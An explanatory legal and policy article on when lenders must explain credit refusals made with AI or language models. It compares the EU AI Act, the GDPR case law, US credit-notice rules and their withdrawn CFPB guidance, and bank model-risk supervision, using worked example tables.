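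The delay may be longer for some applicants than the table shows. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone later changes their design significantly. A private lender that introduces a credit scorer in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could avoid Article 13 for years.

A lender that builds its own credit scorer on a general-purpose model after that date will count as the provider of a high-risk system and will have to ensure that its loan officers can interpret the output. The model's maker must tell the lender what the model can and cannot do, but Article 53 does not require it to make the model interpretable or to help explain a refusal. Parliament's text would have required the maker to give the lender technical access or other assistance, as far as the state of the art allowed. Under the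 final Act, the lender will need to negotiate for that help, find another way to make the output interpretable, or use a simpler model for the decision.

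## Where must an individual decision still be explained?

Older laws may entitle a refused loan applicant to the reasons for the decision, although the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the UK's principles do not. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask about the logic of some automated decisions. Neither law makes an exception for models that nobody can explain, but both require much less than a full account of how a model works.

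### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell her how to get one. The same duty applies when it closes an account, worsens the terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she missed the qualifying score, for example by scoring 570 when 600 was required.

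The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation. This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because a convincing but false reason breaks the rule.

However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may list "length of residence" in its notice without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. According to the commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons a lender must give, but listing more than four is unlikely to help.

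The commentary also describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she scored furthest below that average. The averages below are invented, but the applicant's points come from the scorecard.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
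|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +60 | +40 | +20 | +70 | −10 |
| Missed payments | −90 | −50 | −40 | −30 | −60 |
| Short address history | −20 | −10 | −10 | −25 | +5 |

Missed payments are the first reason under both methods. If the lender gives a second reason, it will be her address history under the first method and her income under the second. Both notices would be lawful, and both would be accurate because the methods measure slightly different things. For a scorecard like this one, SHAP would also give the differences from the average of all applicants if it used that average as its baseline.

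Both methods need a list of factors with separate points, which a language model does not have.

### Complexity is no defence

In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the law did not permit lenders to use algorithms too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. For credit, this had much the same effect as the ban on unexplainable decisions that the UK government suggested two months later and then dropped.

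The bureau also pointed out in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". Running SHAP on every refusal would therefore not have been enough by itself.

Lenders often explain credit decisions using a sample form from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has a checklist of common reasons. In September 2023, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* warned them not to tick the closest box if it was inaccurate or too vague. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender sees the profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history"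 would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

The bureau thought such detail mattered more with complex algorithms, because they may use data that borrowers would not expect to affect a loan. Ten months after ChatGPT's release, it was asking lenders to be more specific, the opposite of what the UK had done in March.

Both circulars set out the bureau's reading of existing law and created no new duties, so less was lost when a later administration withdrew them.

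### What the withdrawal changed

The bureau withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) gives three general reasons. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding documents.

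The notice criticised many of the bureau's past documents for going beyond the law, but it did not identify either circular as one of them. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The Act and the regulation still require creditors to give reasons, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to reflect the factors actually used. In the National Consumer Law Center's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB’s Withdrawal*, Diane Thompson noted that borrowers can still sue and that their lawyers can still cite the bureau's reasoning for its persuasive value.

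The bureau rewrote other parts of Regulation B in April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes concerned discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes. The change on discrimination may make an accurate notice more important. The regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discrimination merely because it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If a language model approves fewer people whose English is poor, the effect on immigrants is no longer enough to show a violation of the regulation. An applicant would have to know that her English had counted against her before she could ask whether the lender intended this, and the notice may be her only way to find out.

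Banks' own advisers still take the duty seriously. The ABA Banking Journal's July *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discussed a bank that had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent US resident because it doubted that his income would continue, although he had a strong credit score and a steady job. The column advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, because his current income was sufficient. The bank could instead say that it was unable to determine whether his income would continue or remain stable.

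The bank was also told not to cite "immigration status" if that was not the actual reason. This part of the advice is more debatable, because the bank came to doubt his income after considering his immigration status. In the bureau's 2023 example, the lender had to disclose the applicant's profession, not only what it inferred about her income. A lender evidently has some freedom to cite either the fact it started from or the conclusion it drew, and the two can give an applicant very different ideas of the reason for the decision.

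The greatest practical change is probably in enforcement. The bureau planned to limit its enforcement to what statutes require and pointed to other federal agencies and the states, which share many of its powers. Borrowers can go to court, but they first need some reason to think a notice is false. An applicant who has missed payments is unlikely to question a letter that gives missed payments as the reason.

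### The logic behind a ten-euro phone contract

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least when a company makes them solely by automated means and they have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 restricts such decisions. In most cases where it allows them, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

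For years, lawyers disagreed about whether "the logic involved" meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that its methods were a trade secret. A federal court ruled against it in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough.

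The customer appealed to Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. According to the Vienna court, the information the agency had supplied suggested that the customer's credit was good, so it could hardly have explained the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The customer must be able to understand which data the agency used and how. The Court derived this from the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who does not know the basis for it.

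The agency could not satisfy this by handing over its algorithm, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be concise or intelligible to an ordinary customer. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender with a scorecard could give without showing the applicant its full table of points.

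The Court also held that complexity does not release a company from the duty to explain, and its ruling binds courts throughout the EU. The American bureau had stated much the same principle in its circulars, which it withdrew less than three months after the ruling.

The Court ruled that a company with trade secrets to protect does not have to tell the customer everything, but it cannot decide by itself what to withhold. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that national law cannot decide the outcome in advance.

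The ruling on secrets may matter less for a lender that uses a language model than it did for Dun & Bradstreet. A credit agency knows its own formula, but this lender may have no way to find out exactly why it rejected the applicant. An authority can order a company to disclose a secret, but not an explanation the company does not have. The authority could still find that the lender has broken the GDPR.

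### A new right in the AI Act

The GDPR right is strongest when a machine makes the decision alone, but most lenders keep a loan officer involved. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Involving a loan officer who nearly always follows the score may therefore not weaken the right.

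Article 86 of the AI Act addresses the same problem more directly. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it.

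The Commission had proposed nothing like this in 2021. Parliament added the right in June 2023, in the same set of amendments that would have required foundation models to be interpretable. The negotiators rejected that requirement but kept a weaker form of the right to an explanation:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Its role in the decision | Its role in the decision |
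| The decision | The main parameters and the related input data | The main elements |
| Harm that counts | Includes harm to socio-economic well-being | Health, safety or fundamental rights |

"Parameters" here meant the factors behind a decision, not the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Under Parliament's text, the applicant could have asked which parts of her file the system had used. "Main elements" could also cover those details, but a lender could argue that a more general answer was enough.

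A credit applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the EU postponed. But the rules that classify a credit scorer as high-risk are inside that chapter and will not apply until the later date.

She may not have to wait. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers many ordinary loans but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess her, she can request a review and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, even if the decision isn't based solely on that processing. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

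### The loan refused on a language model's advice

If a language model recommended refusing the applicant and a loan officer followed the recommendation, the lender would have to explain the refusal differently under each law.

| Law | What would probably satisfy it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | "Missed payments", with any other principal reasons | The lender actually considered these factors |
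| GDPR, if the officer draws strongly on the model | Which data counted, and how a change would have altered the result | The explanation describes what the lender actually did with the data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The model recommended refusal, the officer agreed, and the main elements were these | The account of the model's role and of the decision is accurate |

None of the three requires the lender to describe neurons or parameters. A short letter about missed payments, with an added sentence about the model for Article 86, might satisfy all of them. Whether the letter is faithful depends on how the lender found the reason.

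The cheapest way is to copy it from the model's own explanation. This would produce a sensible letter, but models often leave out what influenced them, so the lender would have little evidence that the letter was true. It would be better to change the file and ask again. Because a model's answers can vary, the lender should submit each version several times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

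| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Missed payments removed | 3 |
| Same facts in more formal English | 12 |

The lender could now truthfully write that, without the missed payments, the model would probably have recommended approval. This is the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested, and it rests on a direct test rather than an estimate of how much each input contributed to the model's recommendation.

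But the applicant's English also mattered, since rewriting it reduced the refusals from 19 to 12. A letter that mentioned only the missed payments would be true but incomplete. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the commentary does not allow a lender with a scoring system to omit any of them. The commentary gives no threshold for what counts as a principal reason, so it is unclear whether a difference of 7 refusals in 20 would qualify.

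The American rule becomes more complicated when a loan officer takes part in the decision. The CFPB commentary distinguishes scoring systems from "judgmental" ones, in which the reasons must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. If a score leaves an application undecided and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. By analogy, an officer who weighs both the file and the model's advice should probably report on both. An officer who merely approves the advice has reviewed very little, so an honest notice would have to give the model's reasons.

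Most of these difficulties disappear if the language model only extracts figures for a scorecard, because the scorecard's points supply the reasons that each of these laws requires.

### Accurate reasons that do not help

An applicant can receive an explanation that satisfies the law and still learn very little from it. "Length of residence" is a lawful reason in the United States, but she cannot tell from it which way the factor worked, how much it counted or whether a change would have made any difference. Even if a notice accurately listed every reason, she could wrongly conclude that fixing one would be enough. Arunkumar V's study of fixed rules suggests this problem could be common.

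*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a conflict between formal detail and simplicity. The Court of Justice recognised this conflict when it refused to accept an algorithm as an explanation. But its solution, a concise explanation, has to leave things out, and the applicant cannot tell what is missing.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that people need grounds for challenging a decision more than they need an account of the mechanism. In their view, explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result in future, and a counterfactual can often do this without revealing how the model works.

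The argument is persuasive for many refusals. If the notice mentions missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, she can check her credit record and may find that it contains somebody else's debt. She can get the mistake corrected without knowing how the model represents debt.

Colorado has taken a similar approach. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a state law that requires companies to send certain disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced. The person can then see the personal data behind the decision, correct errors and ask for a human review. The company may decline the review if it can show with specific evidence that the review is not commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court has temporarily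 restricted its enforcement.

People who can contest a decision still need a faithful explanation of it. If the model refused the applicant because of her informal English but the letter cites her missed payments, she will spend her appeal arguing about the wrong thing. The reviewer may also find the missed payments in her record and confirm the refusal. She needs a short, truthful list of the factors that mattered, which is less than a full account of how the model reached its decision but more than many lenders could guarantee with a language model.

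### What bank supervisors expect

Banks must also satisfy supervisors, who want to know whether a model could cause losses or legal trouble. This question is broader than the applicant's, and evidence of how the model usually performs can partly answer it.

*Managing Explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, is a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It warns that supervisors' existing rules on model risk can be hard to meet with complex AI, and that common explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors adjust the rules to accept less explainability in return for better performance, as long as banks assess and manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it proposes stricter options, such as limiting complex AI to certain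 kinds of risk or setting a minimum for the capital figure the model produces.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends that independent experts challenge a bank's models and that the bank test them before use and monitor them afterwards. When reviewers cannot easily evaluate a model's theory, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Explanation is therefore one kind of evidence, and a bank could rely on comparisons with other models instead.

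The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and promises a request for information on how banks use such systems. It also rescinds its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. A bank that replaced its statistical credit model with a language model would therefore move its credit decisions outside the guidance, although the new model would be much harder to explain. The bank would still be expected to apply suitable controls of its own.

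The OCC's spring 2026 risk report listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework adds no requirements and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged.

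Examiners will consider, among other things, whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale it could use in a notice of refusal. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The loan in the example would probably fall in the second because an officer makes the final decision.

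The OCC also wants that officer to have real influence over the decision. Greenberg Traurig explains that a reviewer may need enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject the system's proposal, and that approving large numbers of cases quickly may not count as effective oversight. The bank generally remains accountable when another company supplies the AI, even if that supplier built its product on a third company's model.

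An examiner with access to a bank's records could test refusals in bulk to check whether the stated reasons match the model's behaviour, which no single applicant could do. Lenders that the OCC does not supervise will not be examined under this framework, though they have the same duty to give applicants reasons.
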